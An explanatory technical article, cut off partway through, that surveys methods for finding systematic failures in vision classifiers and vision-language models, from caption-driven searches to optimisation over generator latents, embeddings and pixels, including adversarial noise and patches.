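# Finding failures of vision models by searching images, generator latents and embeddings instead of words

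## Why a search led by words can miss failures

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. One widely used classifier sometimes labels a fly on a flower as "bee". Failure discovery means finding such errors before a model goes into use. Engineers care most about systematic failures, which recur across many images that share some property (here, the flower), because a single error on one photograph gives them little to fix.

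Many tools for failure discovery use word-led search, in which every hypothesis is a written description. A person or a language model writes down a guess, such as "flies on flowers", and the tool gathers pictures that fit the guess and counts the mistakes. In optimisation-led search, a numerical objective determines which image to try next, and words are used, if at all, only after the failing images are found. The reason to try it is a suspicion that some failures never appear on a written list. How far that suspicion is right depends on what "a failure without a description" means, and the phrase has more than one meaning.

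### Pictures as lists of numbers

A computer stores the photograph of the fly as a long list of numbers, with three colour values for every pixel. An image of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 150,000 numbers. Pixel space is the set of all such lists, and nearly all of them look like static when displayed as images.

A classifier condenses an image's list of pixel values into a much shorter list, the embedding, and predicts the label from it. Training should place the embeddings of pictures with similar content close together, such as flies near other flies. CLIP, which many later systems reuse, embeds pictures and sentences in one shared space, so a photograph of a fly on a flower should be near the words "a fly on a flower". A vision-language model takes a picture and a text and replies in words. Asked which insect is in the photograph, it may wrongly answer "a bee".

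A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it over many small steps. The starting noise is a list of numbers called the latent. A second list, the conditioning vector, normally encodes the written prompt and steers each step. If the image shows a fly on a flower, changing the latent can move the fly to a different petal, while changing the conditioning vector can turn it into a beetle.

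The loss is a number that measures how wrong the target model (the model under test) is on an input. For a picture of a fly, the loss is low when the classifier gives "fly" a high probability, and high when it favours "bee". The gradient is how fast the loss would rise if each number in the input increased slightly, so changing a picture in small steps along the gradient pushes it towards an error. Computing the gradient requires access to the model's weights, which testers call white-box access, while testers with black-box access see only the model's answers.

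### How a word-led search runs

A word-led search starts from a set of descriptions, which a language model usually writes. An image generator then makes pictures from each description, or a search engine finds matching photographs. The target model produces an output for each image, a judge (a person or another model) marks which outputs are wrong, and a final step summarizes the errors in a sentence an engineer can read. Systems differ mainly in where the first descriptions come from.

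The fly and the bee belong to Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*. Their target was a ResNet-50, a standard classifier that learned its labels from the ImageNet photograph collection. They first had Imagen, a text-to-image generator, draw realistic photographs of flies from a prompt that named only the insect. They kept the pictures that the classifier got wrong, grouped them by wrong label and visual similarity, and ran them through Flamingo, a captioning model, which produced a few short sentences on each: the background is blurred, the fly is in focus, it is on a yellow flower. Those captions went back into Imagen as prompts. A caption z counts as a discovery for the true label y when

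P(wrong answer | images made from z and y) > P(wrong answer | images made from y alone).

Finally, they tested the caption's sentences one by one and dropped adjectives until only "it is on a flower" was left. Adding those words raised the share of flies that the classifier labelled as bees from 0.0014% to 0.72%, a factor of 497. Finding twenty such errors took about 1.4 million images with the plain prompt and about 2,800 with the longer one. In real photographs from Google Image Search, thirty per query, the classifier mistook no flies for bees for the query "fly" and two for "fly on flower". Two in thirty is weak evidence, but a second failure followed the same pattern, with the number of crayfish in nets mistaken for chain-link fences rising from none to four.

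Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, looked for failures in CLIP's text encoder, the component that turns a sentence into an embedding. Their system, MultiMon, finds pairs of sentences that CLIP embeds almost identically but a text-only encoder keeps apart. If "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups" form such a pair, CLIP has probably failed to encode the difference. MultiMon gives GPT-4 the 150 such pairs with the highest CLIP similarity and prompts it to describe general patterns. Across two collections of sentences, GPT-4 identified 14 patterns, including negation, quantifiers and sentences that swap who does what to whom. It then wrote new pairs for each pattern. Of 100 such pairs, 80 led an image generator to produce at least one wrong picture, compared with about 20 for a baseline that started from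 random pairs.

MultiMon falls between the two approaches. It finds confusions by computing similarity and uses a language model only to sort them, but it searches a corpus of sentences, so every candidate is already in words.

A system from April 2026 goes further and trains the part that makes the proposals. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, set a questioner, itself a vision-language model, to write two questions about each of 1,000 photographs. The target model answers, and a larger verifier model checks whether the question was fair and whether the answer was right. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, then adjusts the questioner. The reward for a question is

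R = a · (d₁ + d₂) · V · (1 − C) − b · (1 − V),

where V is 1 for a valid question and 0 otherwise, C is 1 if the target answered correctly, and a and b are fixed weights. The term d₁ is large when the question differs in meaning from questions that already caught the target out on the same photograph. The term d₂ shrinks as an opening such as "How many" becomes common. A number drives the training here, yet the search is still word-led: the photographs are fixed, and each hypothesis is a written question.

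In one test, the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was both questioner and target. The target got 47.58% of the valid questions wrong when the questioner was trained with reinforcement learning, against 39.89% for the best method without it. The trained questioner's questions covered 126 skills, against 109 for the untrained model, and 11 skills, including damage detection and part comparison, appeared only in the runs with reinforcement learning. The paper's conclusion reports 16% more failures, but the two figures it gives, 126 and 109, are counts of skills. The other methods covered six skills that the trained questioners missed.

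When Jain and colleagues removed both diversity terms, the questioner settled on a few templates that reliably worked, so the error rate rose to 66.70% while the number of skills fell to 108. Human annotators agreed with the automatic evaluator on 80% of verdicts about whether a question was valid and 75% of verdicts about whether the target had failed it. Disagreement on a quarter of the failure verdicts is large compared with the gap of under eight points. The ranking of methods still holds if the evaluator's mistakes affect all of them about equally, and the paper reports that its human study supported the gain.

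### Three meanings of "no verbal description"

The examples that follow are invented, and all concern the classifier that mistakes flies for bees.

Suppose a vision model errs whenever the blurred background has a certain mix of coarse and fine mottling. Some of those backgrounds are lichen, some are gravel and one is a woollen jumper, but many other backgrounds of lichen, gravel and wool cause no errors. The word "mottled" is far too broad. A page of measurements would specify the property, but the failure is unnameable, meaning that no short phrase in ordinary vocabulary picks out the failing images.

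Now suppose the classifier errs on flies that have settled on a printed barcode. "A fly on a barcode" is easy to say in words, a generator could draw it, and a captioner would mention it. But the failure is unproposed, meaning that nobody has listed it as something to test, and nothing about flies, bees or classifiers would lead a person or a language model to suggest it.

A search led by words can miss a failure even when someone has thought to describe it, because the tools that convert between words and images may lose the detail. Suppose a vision model makes errors on flies whose left wing rests over the right, but not on flies whose right wing rests over the left. An entomologist might well suggest testing this. But a generator may draw the wings either way whatever the prompt specifies, a captioner may write only "a fly with folded wings", and a text encoder may give descriptions of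 the two positions nearly the same embedding.

Whether a failure is unnameable, unproposed or lost in conversion can change. Whether it can be named depends on the vocabulary, and vocabularies grow. Photographers, for example, have the word "bokeh" for the look of the out-of-focus parts of a picture, which most people see but cannot name. If someone named the mottling and taught the name with examples, people could start proposing it, but it might then get lost in conversion because no generator had learned the new word. Whether a failure gets proposed depends on the proposer and the budget. One barcode photograph in an error log is enough to prompt the proposal, and a long enough list of proposals will also include it. Whether a failure is lost in conversion depends on the tools, so a better generator can recover a failure that a cheaper captioner will lose again.

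It is not always clear whether a failure is impossible to put into words or whether the right words just haven't been found. Wiles and colleagues show a picture of a crayfish that their classifier labelled a chain-link fence. They write that the reason is immediately obvious to a human viewer, but they found it difficult to put into a succinct caption. Flamingo's caption described the crayfish as orange, with two antennae, and facing the camera, which was accurate but did not help recreate the error. Whether a more patient writer could have found a caption that did is an open question.

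Some algebra shows why the kinds are hard to tell apart from the results of a search. Let the classifier err at rate e₁ on images that have the troublesome property and at a lower rate e₀ on the rest. Let q₀ be the share of images with the property among those made from the bare label, and q the share among those made from a phrase z. If nothing else about the phrase affects the error rate, then adding it raises the measured rate by

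(q − q₀) · (e₁ − e₀).

Whether a search led by words finds a failure depends on the first bracket. For an unnameable failure, no short phrase raises q far above q₀. For an unproposed failure, a phrase with q near 1 exists but is never tried. For a failure that the generator loses, a reader of the phrase would expect q to be near 1, but the generated images give a q close to q₀. If e₁ is 50%, e₀ is 0.4% and the property is almost absent from the ordinary images, a phrase that works produces errors on half its images. A phrase that puts the property into one image in a hundred produces about nine errors per thousand, compared with four for the bare label, and a tester with a few hundred images will not notice the difference. A search that finds nothing therefore doesn't show which kind of failure it missed. Having people sort real photographs by the phrase would separate some of the cases.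 If their sorting predicts the errors, the phrase was sound and the tools were at fault.

### What each step lets through

A search that tests only proposed descriptions misses any failure whose description is never proposed, including failures that can't be put into words. Systems differ in how much they restrict the descriptions. In *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023), a language model edits the caption of a real photograph along five preset factors (subject, object, background, adjective, and medium, such as painting or sketch), and a diffusion generator edits the photograph to match. *FuzzingRL* (2026), a tester for vision-language models, works from 24 preset sub-dimensions of ability. Neither list rules out a barcode, which would fit under *LANCE*'s "background", but neither makes a test with one likely. Prabhu and colleagues defend the use of language because it keeps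 the salient features of a picture while "abstracting away irrelevant detail". Captions do this for people, but a classifier may rely on the detail that people find irrelevant.

Tong and colleagues provide the best direct evidence that a language model can fail to propose failures it could describe. They asked GPT-4 to list CLIP's weaknesses without showing it the mined pairs. It named two of the 14, homonyms and "subtle differences", and the new pairs it wrote for those two fooled CLIP only 29.3% of the time on average. The twelve it missed included negation and quantifiers. GPT-4 had the words to describe all twelve but no reason to choose them over others. The result concerns one model from 2023, and a newer one with more attempts might name more.

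The image pipeline of Wiles and colleagues found that a green background raises the rate at which the classifier labels a Persian cat a snow leopard, to 0.0032%. A prompt that placed the cat in snow gave a rate five times as high, 0.016%. The pipeline did not find the snow setting itself because it captions only images generated from the bare label, so it is likely to miss scenes that the generator seldom draws.

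A search led by words can get beyond its starting list of suspected failures if it uses the failures it finds to guide the next round. In *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), a stronger teacher model probes a small vision-language model, groups the new failures after each round and rewrites its list of weaknesses. Over successive rounds, this process replaced every starting hypothesis and added categories that none of them covered, such as refusals and gibberish arithmetic. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) reports something similar for a search that retrieves images instead of generating them. On broad topics such as a photo of a banana, retrieval found more failures when it built on earlier ones than when it used the topic's name alone. But feedback needs a first failing example, so the fly on the barcode has to turn up once by luck. The teacher also names the new categories using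 its existing vocabulary, so feedback doesn't help with the mottling.

Details in a prompt can be lost when a generator draws the picture. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a caption survives this step. Three captioning models described the same images, and a text classifier could tell which model had written a caption 99.70% of the time. The researchers then had generators draw new pictures from the captions and trained an image classifier to tell which model's caption each picture came from. Its accuracy was at most about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing. The gap barely changed when they reduced the captions to keywords (93% from the text, 43% from the pictures), so writing style alone does not explain it. When a prompt specified "dark blue" or a high camera angle, the picture often did not show it.

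Tao and colleagues also traced where the information disappears. The text encoders that feed the generators kept nearly all of it (99.74% for T5 and 94.14% for CLIP), so the loss occurs in the later stages of image generation. This is compatible with MultiMon's finding that CLIP's text encoder fails on hundreds of sentence pairs, because an encoder can preserve plenty of clues about who wrote a caption and still blur "few" and "many". In the wings example, the detail could be lost at either stage. Fetching real photographs avoids the generation stage, but a search engine that matches phrases to photographs through CLIP embeddings would still confuse whatever CLIP's encoder confuses. Generators can also leave out whole objects. One prompt from Wiles and colleagues, for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side, produced a lemon and no visible saltshaker.

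Testing the target model doesn't itself hide failures. If the images have the property that causes errors, the model will make those errors whether or not anyone can name the property. An unnameable failure can therefore appear by accident in the raw results of a word-led search, as a few wrong answers on images of flies obtained for another purpose, but whether anyone notices it depends on what happens to the results next.

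Many failures can be lost in the last step, when the results are summarized. MultiMon collected more than two million suspicious pairs from the larger of its two sets of sentences, but GPT-4 was given only 150 at a time. Jain and colleagues leave any skill with 20 or fewer questions out of their count of skills, which is a sensible guard against noise but also hides rare failures. Two recent papers measured how much can be lost when the summary consists of captions. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has about 50 multiple-choice questions for each of 657 images. GPT-5 answered close to 98% correctly from the images. When a text-only model had to answer from GPT-5's captions, the score fell by about nine points, and for other strong commercial models it fell by as much as 16. Some of that drop will be due to the text-only model's own mistakes. *Read Before You Use* (2026) replaced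 stored images with captions, and only 60.8% to 67.3% of 245 cases still contained the answer to the accompanying question. One caption described a whiteboard but left out that some of the dates on it had been crossed out.

Part of the problem is that short captions leave out details. In Yang and colleagues' tests, lengthening captions from about 21 words to about 317 raised scores by 34 points on average, while extending them to 471 words added almost nothing. The longer captions recovered a great deal for text in documents and on product pages, which suggests that the captioner had the information but left it out of the short captions. They recovered much less for scenes meant for robots. Failure reports tend to be closer to the short captions because engineers want one sentence. Wiles and colleagues deliberately shortened their captions, which would leave out any property that takes forty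 words to state.

A search that captions its failures and draws new pictures from the captions has these problems in every round. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) describes 700 loops that repeatedly captioned a picture and redrew it for 100 rounds, with no target model or other aim. One began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents and ended with a luxurious red room. All 700 ended in one of about a dozen stock scenes, such as stormy lighthouses and gothic cathedrals. Across combinations of four captioners and four generators, the choice of captioner accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how far the content moved from one step to the next, and the choice of generator for 0.2%. A failure search will not drift that far, because it captions and redraws only once or a few times and checks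 the error rate as it goes. Drift in this direction still hurts the search, because unusual details disappear first.

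## Setting the objective and deciding whether the model is wrong

An optimisation-led search uses no captions, so it cannot lose details in them, but its objective largely determines which failures it can find. Deciding whether the target model is wrong also requires a correct answer, and nobody has recorded one for an image that the search has just generated.

### Five objectives

In the formulas below, p(k | x) is the probability the target model assigns to label k for image x, and y is the label the tester expects.

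The most direct objective makes a wrong answer more probable. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, minimised

p(y | x) − max{p(k | x) over all k other than y},

which becomes negative as soon as the classifier changes its answer. Their search makes 25 random variants of an image generator's latent, keeps the ten with the lowest scores, recombines and perturbs those, and stops at the first negative value. Because it stops there, it tends to return images just past the border between two labels, where a person may hesitate too.

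A search can also look for images on which two models disagree. To make model A answer a while model B answers b, it maximises

min{p_A(a | x), p_B(b | x)},

which is high only when both models are confident. This tends to find places where the models have learned different rules, and it needs no expected label.

Feature visualisation maximises the activation of one neuron, hⱼ(x), or of a direction v across many neurons, v · h(x). It tends to produce exaggerated images. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), an optimised image activated the face area in a model of brain responses about four times as strongly as a portrait photograph did. The objective contains no label, so a strong activation is only a clue to what the model responds to, and someone still has to connect it to a wrong answer.

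With embeddings, the search looks for a pair of images x and x′ that the target model treats as alike and a reference model does not. It maximises

sim(f(x), f(x′)) − sim(g(x), g(x′)),

where f and g are the embeddings of the target and the reference, and sim is a measure of similarity. MultiMon applied the same idea to sentences. Reversing the sign finds pairs that the target wrongly keeps apart. If the search instead fixes x, starts x′ from noise and minimises the distance between f(x) and f(x′), the result is a metamer, an image that matches another inside the model and may look nothing like it to a person. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) optimises whole sets of faces so that several models' patterns of similarity come apart. On randomly sampled faces, the early layers of different models had looked much the same.

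The last objective looks for the smallest edit that changes the answer:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖, subject to the target giving x′ a different label from x.

Riccio and Tonella (2022) describe pixel-editing tools in similar terms in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. These tools tend to find faint noise, which Riccio and Tonella consider more relevant to security than to ordinary testing because cameras seldom produce it. If the search instead measures distance in a generator's latent space, the smallest edit can be visible and realistic.

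### Controversial stimuli

If one model reads a digit as 3 and another reads it as 7, at least one of them is wrong, whichever digit it is. A search for disagreement can therefore run without a judge and consult one only at the end. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, used this to find out which classifiers come closest to human vision. They compared nine classifiers of handwritten digits and seven classifiers of small colour photographs in ten categories. Their models could report several labels at once, so the score needed four terms:

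min{p_A(a | x), 1 − p_A(b | x), p_B(b | x), 1 − p_B(a | x)}.

Each model must detect its own target label and reject the other model's. Every image began as random noise, and the optimiser changed the pixels until the score stopped rising. Ten labels give 90 ordered pairs to target for each pair of models. From the resulting images, Golan and colleagues chose the set of 20 with the highest total score in which each label was a target equally often.

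Thirty people then rated how probable it was that each digit appeared in 720 of these digit images and 100 ordinary ones. Sixty people did the same for the photograph classifiers, split into two groups that each rated a separate batch of 420 synthetic images. When both models in a pair had learned only to map images to labels, the images were mostly meaningless to people, although both models were confident. The best predictor of the digit ratings was a model that learns what each digit looks like and picks the one that best accounts for the image. For photographs, the best predictor was a hybrid of this approach and learning to map images to labels. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

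On ordinary digits, the model that had done best overall fell behind those that had learned only labels, so a ranking from synthetic images does not carry over to everyday use. In a pilot for the photograph experiment, some human raters gave zero to every image that looked unnatural, so Golan and colleagues told participants that each image contained hints of at least one category and offered a bonus for spotting hard ones. These instructions and the bonus help to rank models, but they make the ratings a poor guide to whether an image shows anything at all.

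A follow-up, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026), dealt with the meaningless images by searching the inputs of a GAN, an older type of image generator, so that every image had object-like forms. It compared four ImageNet classifiers, all trained to resist small adversarial changes, by setting them against one another. Sixty people looked at 1,008 images and chose between the two labels at issue. Each classifier matched 48.6% to 51.3% of the human answers on images that targeted it, while the majority view of the other participants matched 85.0% to 86.8%.

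Part of that result follows from the design. The two targeted models always give opposite answers and a person must pick one of them, so exactly one model matches each human answer and the average match rate has to be 50%. But the design allowed one model to match people more often than the others, and none did. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a model with the same boundaries as people would have matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the answers.

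The weakness of disagreement as an objective is that errors common to both models stay invisible. If both classifiers label the fly on the flower "bee", p_B(fly | x) is close to zero, the score is too, and the optimiser moves elsewhere. Data on 17 other robust classifiers, which had no part in making the images, suggest how common this could be. On average they matched an individual participant's answer 67.3% of the time, whereas two participants matched each other 81.3% of the time. Two classifiers agreed on 67.2% of images. If a match with a participant counts as correct and the classifiers erred independently, they would agree on only

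0.673² + 0.327² ≈ 56%.

The extra 11 points suggest that the models share many mistakes, although images that people found ambiguous may account for some of the gap. A second model with different training data or a different method should share fewer errors with the target. Shared errors also limit DiG-IN, which uses a diffusion generator to find images on which two classifiers disagree.

### The judge problem

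*Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) defines a failing test as an input x for which

f(x) ≠ O(x),

where f(x) is the model's answer and O(x) is the correct one. A tester who could compute O for every image would have no need to train f. Every search therefore uses a stand-in for O, and many simply assume that the label they started with still applies.

Maryam and colleagues checked that assumption with people. In one test, they started with 87 generated teddy bears that a classifier labelled correctly, and the search turned 86 of them into apparent errors. Two people looked at each image and agreed that 79 showed a recognisable object, but only 39 still showed a teddy bear. In the other 40, the optimiser had changed the true answer, which is often the easiest way to lower the probability of "teddy bear". With the same type of generator and the same step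 size, the share of apparent errors that passed both checks ranged from 65 of 71 for pizzas to 6 of 44 for handwritten digits.

Optimising an image can also change people's answers. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes digit images that were optimised to make models disagree and that steered which digit participants reported.

Automatic checks catch some invalid images. Riccio and Tonella call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the labels. They compared the judgments of 220 people with those of two automated validators, which reject an image when a network trained on the same data as the classifier reconstructs it poorly. The validators agreed with people 78% of the time and did worse on complex images. The validators test only whether an image belongs to the right domain, so they would accept a handwritten 4 that has turned into a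 clear 9.

### VLTest

The correct answer for a vision-language model depends on both the picture and the text, so it is easier to change by accident. *VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, October 2026) changes a photograph, the text that goes with it, or both. To guard against this problem, it reports a failure only after a judge has confirmed that the original answer still holds.

VLTest edits images with a VQGAN, a network that compresses a picture into a grid of codes and decodes the grid back into a picture. The grid has 32 by 32 cells, each holding one of 8,192 codes. VLTest takes the 15 most common codes in a photograph and replaces each with another code wherever it occurs. The less similar the new code is to the old one, the more the picture changes. For the text, one language model paraphrases the sentence and another substitutes single words. Filters then discard variants whose meaning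 has probably changed.

A search without an objective can find more failures than one that follows an objective. VLTest edits images by trying the replacement codes in a fixed order, with no objective to guide it. Under the same limit on calls to the target, these edits produced 1.8 to 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as an adapted version of SINVAD, a genetic search that lowers the target's score for the right answer.

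The judge is Llama-4-Maverick, a vision-language model from a different family than any of the targets. In one call, it receives the original input, the known answer and the changed input, and decides whether the answer still holds. This call omits the target's output, so the output cannot influence the decision. In a separate call, the judge receives the target's output and decides whether that output is wrong. An input on which the target departs from the known answer is a candidate, and it becomes a confirmed failure only if the known answer still holds and the output is wrong.

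Some failures appear only when image and text both change. To attribute a failure to the combination, VLTest compares four matched cells:

| | Original text | Changed text |
|---|---|---|
| **Original image** | target must be right | target must be right |
| **Changed image** | target must be right | target must be wrong |

The VQGAN alters small details even when no code changes, so the "original image" in the table is the VQGAN's reconstruction of the photograph. In one case, the original question was "What color are the donuts?" and a target answered "brown" in three cells. It answered "yellow" when the shading had shifted and the question had been changed to "Which color do these donuts have?"

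Duan and colleagues ran VLTest on six combinations of a task and a specialised model. The judge confirmed 121,235 of 148,314 candidates, or 81.7%. In most of the rest, 14.8% of all candidates, the correct answer had changed. Among the 110,152 joint candidates, in which both image and text had changed, the four-cell test rejected 22.5%. Checking the joint input alone rejected 19.7%, and checking the two cells with a single change added only 2.8 points. Some of those 2.8 points come from contradictory judgments, in which the judge ruled that the known answer still held and then marked it wrong. In 8.3% of joint candidates, each edit alone kept the answer but the two together changed it, which checking the edits separately could not have caught.

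The four cells show that neither edit caused the failure alone, but the two edits need not interact beyond adding their effects. In 83.5% of the joint failures with usable scores, each edit pushed the model moderately towards the wrong answer, and the two pushes added up to a failure.

Two graduate students labelled each input in samples of the reported failures, and a third settled disagreements. Their labels matched the judge's on 88.8% to 94.6% of the inputs, depending on the task and the type of failure. Each figure for joint failures is based on only 20 to 39 labels. For statements about pairs of images, the estimated agreement of 89.5% has a 95% confidence interval from 75% to 97%.

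### When the search optimises against the judge

Suppose a search returns 1,000 candidates, of which 300 are real failures. The judge accepts 95% of the real failures and 10% of the rest. It therefore accepts 285 real failures and 70 false ones, so 285 of the 355 accepted candidates are real, a precision of 80%. In general,

precision = r·s / (r·s + (1 − r)·f),

where r is the share of candidates that are real failures, s is the judge's acceptance rate for those, and f is its acceptance rate for the others.

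High precision can come from a good judge or from a high r. In VLTest, much of it seems to come from r. The students' labels suggest that about 92% of the confirmed candidates and perhaps 10% of the rejected ones were real failures. If so, about 77% of all candidates were real, and the judge accepted roughly 28% of the false ones. These estimates are rough because the students checked rejections only among joint candidates. If they are about right, the same judge would reach a precision of only about 60% on a batch in which 30% of the candidates were real.

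So far, the search has not been selecting for the judge's mistakes. If the objective includes the judge's verdict, the optimiser will select for false acceptances as well as real failures, because both raise the objective equally. Suppose the search retries each rejected candidate from the earlier 1,000 with small alterations that never turn a false failure into a real one. If each try has an independent 10% chance of acceptance, the judge will have accepted, on average, 1 − 0.9ⁿ of the false candidates after n tries.

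| Tries allowed per candidate | Real failures accepted | False failures accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 285 | 70 | 80% |
| 5 | 300 | 287 | 51% |
| 10 | 300 | 456 | 40% |
| 20 | 300 | 615 | 33% |

Precision falls towards 30%, the share of real failures in the original batch. At 30%, a candidate the judge accepts is no more likely to be a real failure than one picked at random from that batch. Meanwhile the number of accepted candidates rises from 355 to 915, which anyone tracking only that count could mistake for progress.

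In practice, retries are not independent. A judge that correctly rejects a picture will usually reject a near copy too, which slows the decline in precision. An optimiser that maximises the judge's score speeds up the decline, and can push precision below 30% if false acceptances are easier to produce than real failures. Duan and colleagues applied their judge only after the search had finished, so their precision figures don't reflect this effect of optimisation.

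### Choosing a judge

A judge should make different mistakes from the target. A judge from the target's own family may repeat the target's error and mark it correct, just as a search for disagreement between models misses the errors they share. Duan and colleagues chose a judge from outside the targets' families and an image filter that doesn't use the vision encoder two of the targets are built on. DASH, which looks for objects that vision-language models wrongly report, uses an object detector as its judge. Even models with different names or designs may not be independent, since many learn from overlapping collections of photographs.

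People should label a random sample of the candidates the judge accepts, deciding the correct answer for each before seeing the target's output. They should also be able to answer "neither", an option that participants in the study by Reznik and colleagues did not have. If precision is near 90%, 35 labels give a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and 140 labels give about five. People should also label a smaller sample of rejected candidates to estimate how many real failures the judge rejects.

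If the search has to use a judge's score while it runs, the tester can leave a second judge out of the objective and use it only to check the finished images. If the search judge accepts a growing share of images from round to round but the held-out judge does not, the optimiser is probably exploiting the search judge's mistakes. This check is no longer reliable once testers use the held-out judge's verdicts to tune settings or decide when to stop. The two judges may also share mistakes, so the sample that people review should include images from the last rounds, when the optimiser has had the most chances to find those mistakes.

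## Searching pixels: adversarial noise, textures and patches

The most direct optimisation-led search works on pixels. It starts from a photograph, changes its colour values and keeps the changes that improve the objective. A picture altered on purpose to make a model err is called an adversarial example. Many pixel searches limit the size of the change so that they don't need a judge. If no colour value moves by more than 8 of its 255 levels, a picture of a fly should still show a fly, so the original label should still be correct. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found that people made relatively few errors in naming photographs altered by up to 16 levels, so this assumption seems sound.

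### How small changes add up

Suppose a label's score is a weighted sum of the image's n colour values, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, n = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. Let each value change by at most ε = 8/255, and let the average size of a weight be m = 0.001. If every value moves in the direction that raises the score, the score shifts by

ε · m · n = 8/255 × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 4.7.

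If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out. With weights of equal size, the typical shift is

ε · m · √n ≈ 0.01.

If the score is the logarithm of the odds of "bee" against "fly", a shift of 4.7 multiplies those odds by about 110. A classifier that gave "fly" a probability of 98% would then give "bee" about 70%. The random pattern changes every value by just as much but leaves "fly" at 98%.

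Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument and turned it into a search with a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x).

This step made one network mislabel 89.4% of images of handwritten digits, with changes of up to a quarter of the brightness range. Training the same kind of network on such altered images cut that error rate to 17.9%, while training on images with random noise of the same size left it above 86%.

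Unlike a single weighted sum, a real network's score bends as the image changes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more bends along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one, which contradicts the argument's main premise. The arithmetic still explains how thousands of invisible changes can matter, but it does not predict how far a given network's score will move.

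Projected gradient descent copes better with the bends because it takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used it to train more robust classifiers. Each step is

x ← clip(x + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x)),

where α is a small step size, and clip pulls any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to the limit. The result is a pattern made for one photograph, which by itself is an error on one image.

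### One pattern for many photographs

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that causes errors on most photographs it is added to. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) describes a search that builds such a pattern one photograph at a time. If the current pattern already changes the classifier's label for a photograph, the search moves to the next one. Otherwise, it computes the smallest addition that changes the label, adds it to the pattern, and brings the pattern back within a size limit. The search goes through the photographs repeatedly until the pattern works on a chosen share of them.

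A pattern was made for each of six ImageNet classifiers, using 10,000 photographs and changing pixel values by at most 10 levels. The patterns changed the label on 78% to 94% of 50,000 other photographs. These figures include photographs whose original label was wrong, so they are not quite error rates. The pattern made for VGG-19 also changed more than 53% of labels on each of the other five classifiers.

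Running the search on the same photographs in a different order produced a nearly unrelated pattern that also worked. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a network on ten patterns found for it, a new search found another that changed 76.2% of labels, down from 93.7% before retraining. Each pattern is therefore one example of a broad weakness, and blocking the known patterns fixes little of it.

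### Textures with four settings

Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, searched only four numbers. These were the settings of their version of Perlin noise, a recipe that film studios use to draw natural-looking textures. They set two wavelengths, the amount of detail and the frequency of the bands. The researchers drew 1,000 Perlin textures at random and added each one to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 16 levels. With the median texture, the classifier Inception v3 mislabeled 57.7% of the photographs, compared with 27.0% for random noise of the same size and 22.3% for no noise.

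One texture often works on several classifiers. The table gives the error rates for a single Perlin texture.

| Classifier | Unaltered photographs | With the texture |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 86.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 77.4% |
| Inception v3 | 22.3% | 73.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 20.1% | 58.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, trained on adversarial examples | 20.1% | 45.9% |

The search needs no gradients because it has only four settings to tune. Co and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next settings. A texture tuned on 50 photographs caused errors on 71.4% of the 5,000, about the same as the top 2% of random draws. Tuning helped more when the search could pick a different texture for each photograph. It then succeeded on 91.6% of the photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, after an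 average of seven queries, compared with about 36 for random settings.

Most of these textures have no name, but the four settings specify each one exactly, so a tester can redraw it and vary one setting at a time. Co and colleagues did something similar with Gabor noise, which scatters small striped patches over the image. Of its four settings, only the wavelength of the stripes clearly predicted the error rate, with correlations from 0.52 to 0.90 depending on the classifier. A tester could use such settings to report a failure that has no name, like the one with mottled backgrounds.

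The pattern is harder to infer from the wrong labels. With one Gabor texture, 37.8% of the misclassified photographs were labelled "window screen", which does describe how such a texture looks. Another texture fooled the network almost as often, but its most common wrong label, "quilt", accounted for only 6.0% of the errors. Co and colleagues suspect that the textures trigger simple features in a network's early layers that look much like the textures when visualised.

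The textures also affected YOLO v3, which draws boxes around objects. Three quarters of the Perlin textures at least halved its average precision, a combined score for finding objects and labelling them correctly. The detector mostly missed people in the altered images and seldom reported people who were not there.

### Patches

A patch drops the limit on how much each pixel may change and instead covers only part of the picture. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, looked for a patch p that maximises the average, over photographs x, positions l and transformations t, of

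log P(target label | x with p pasted at l after t).

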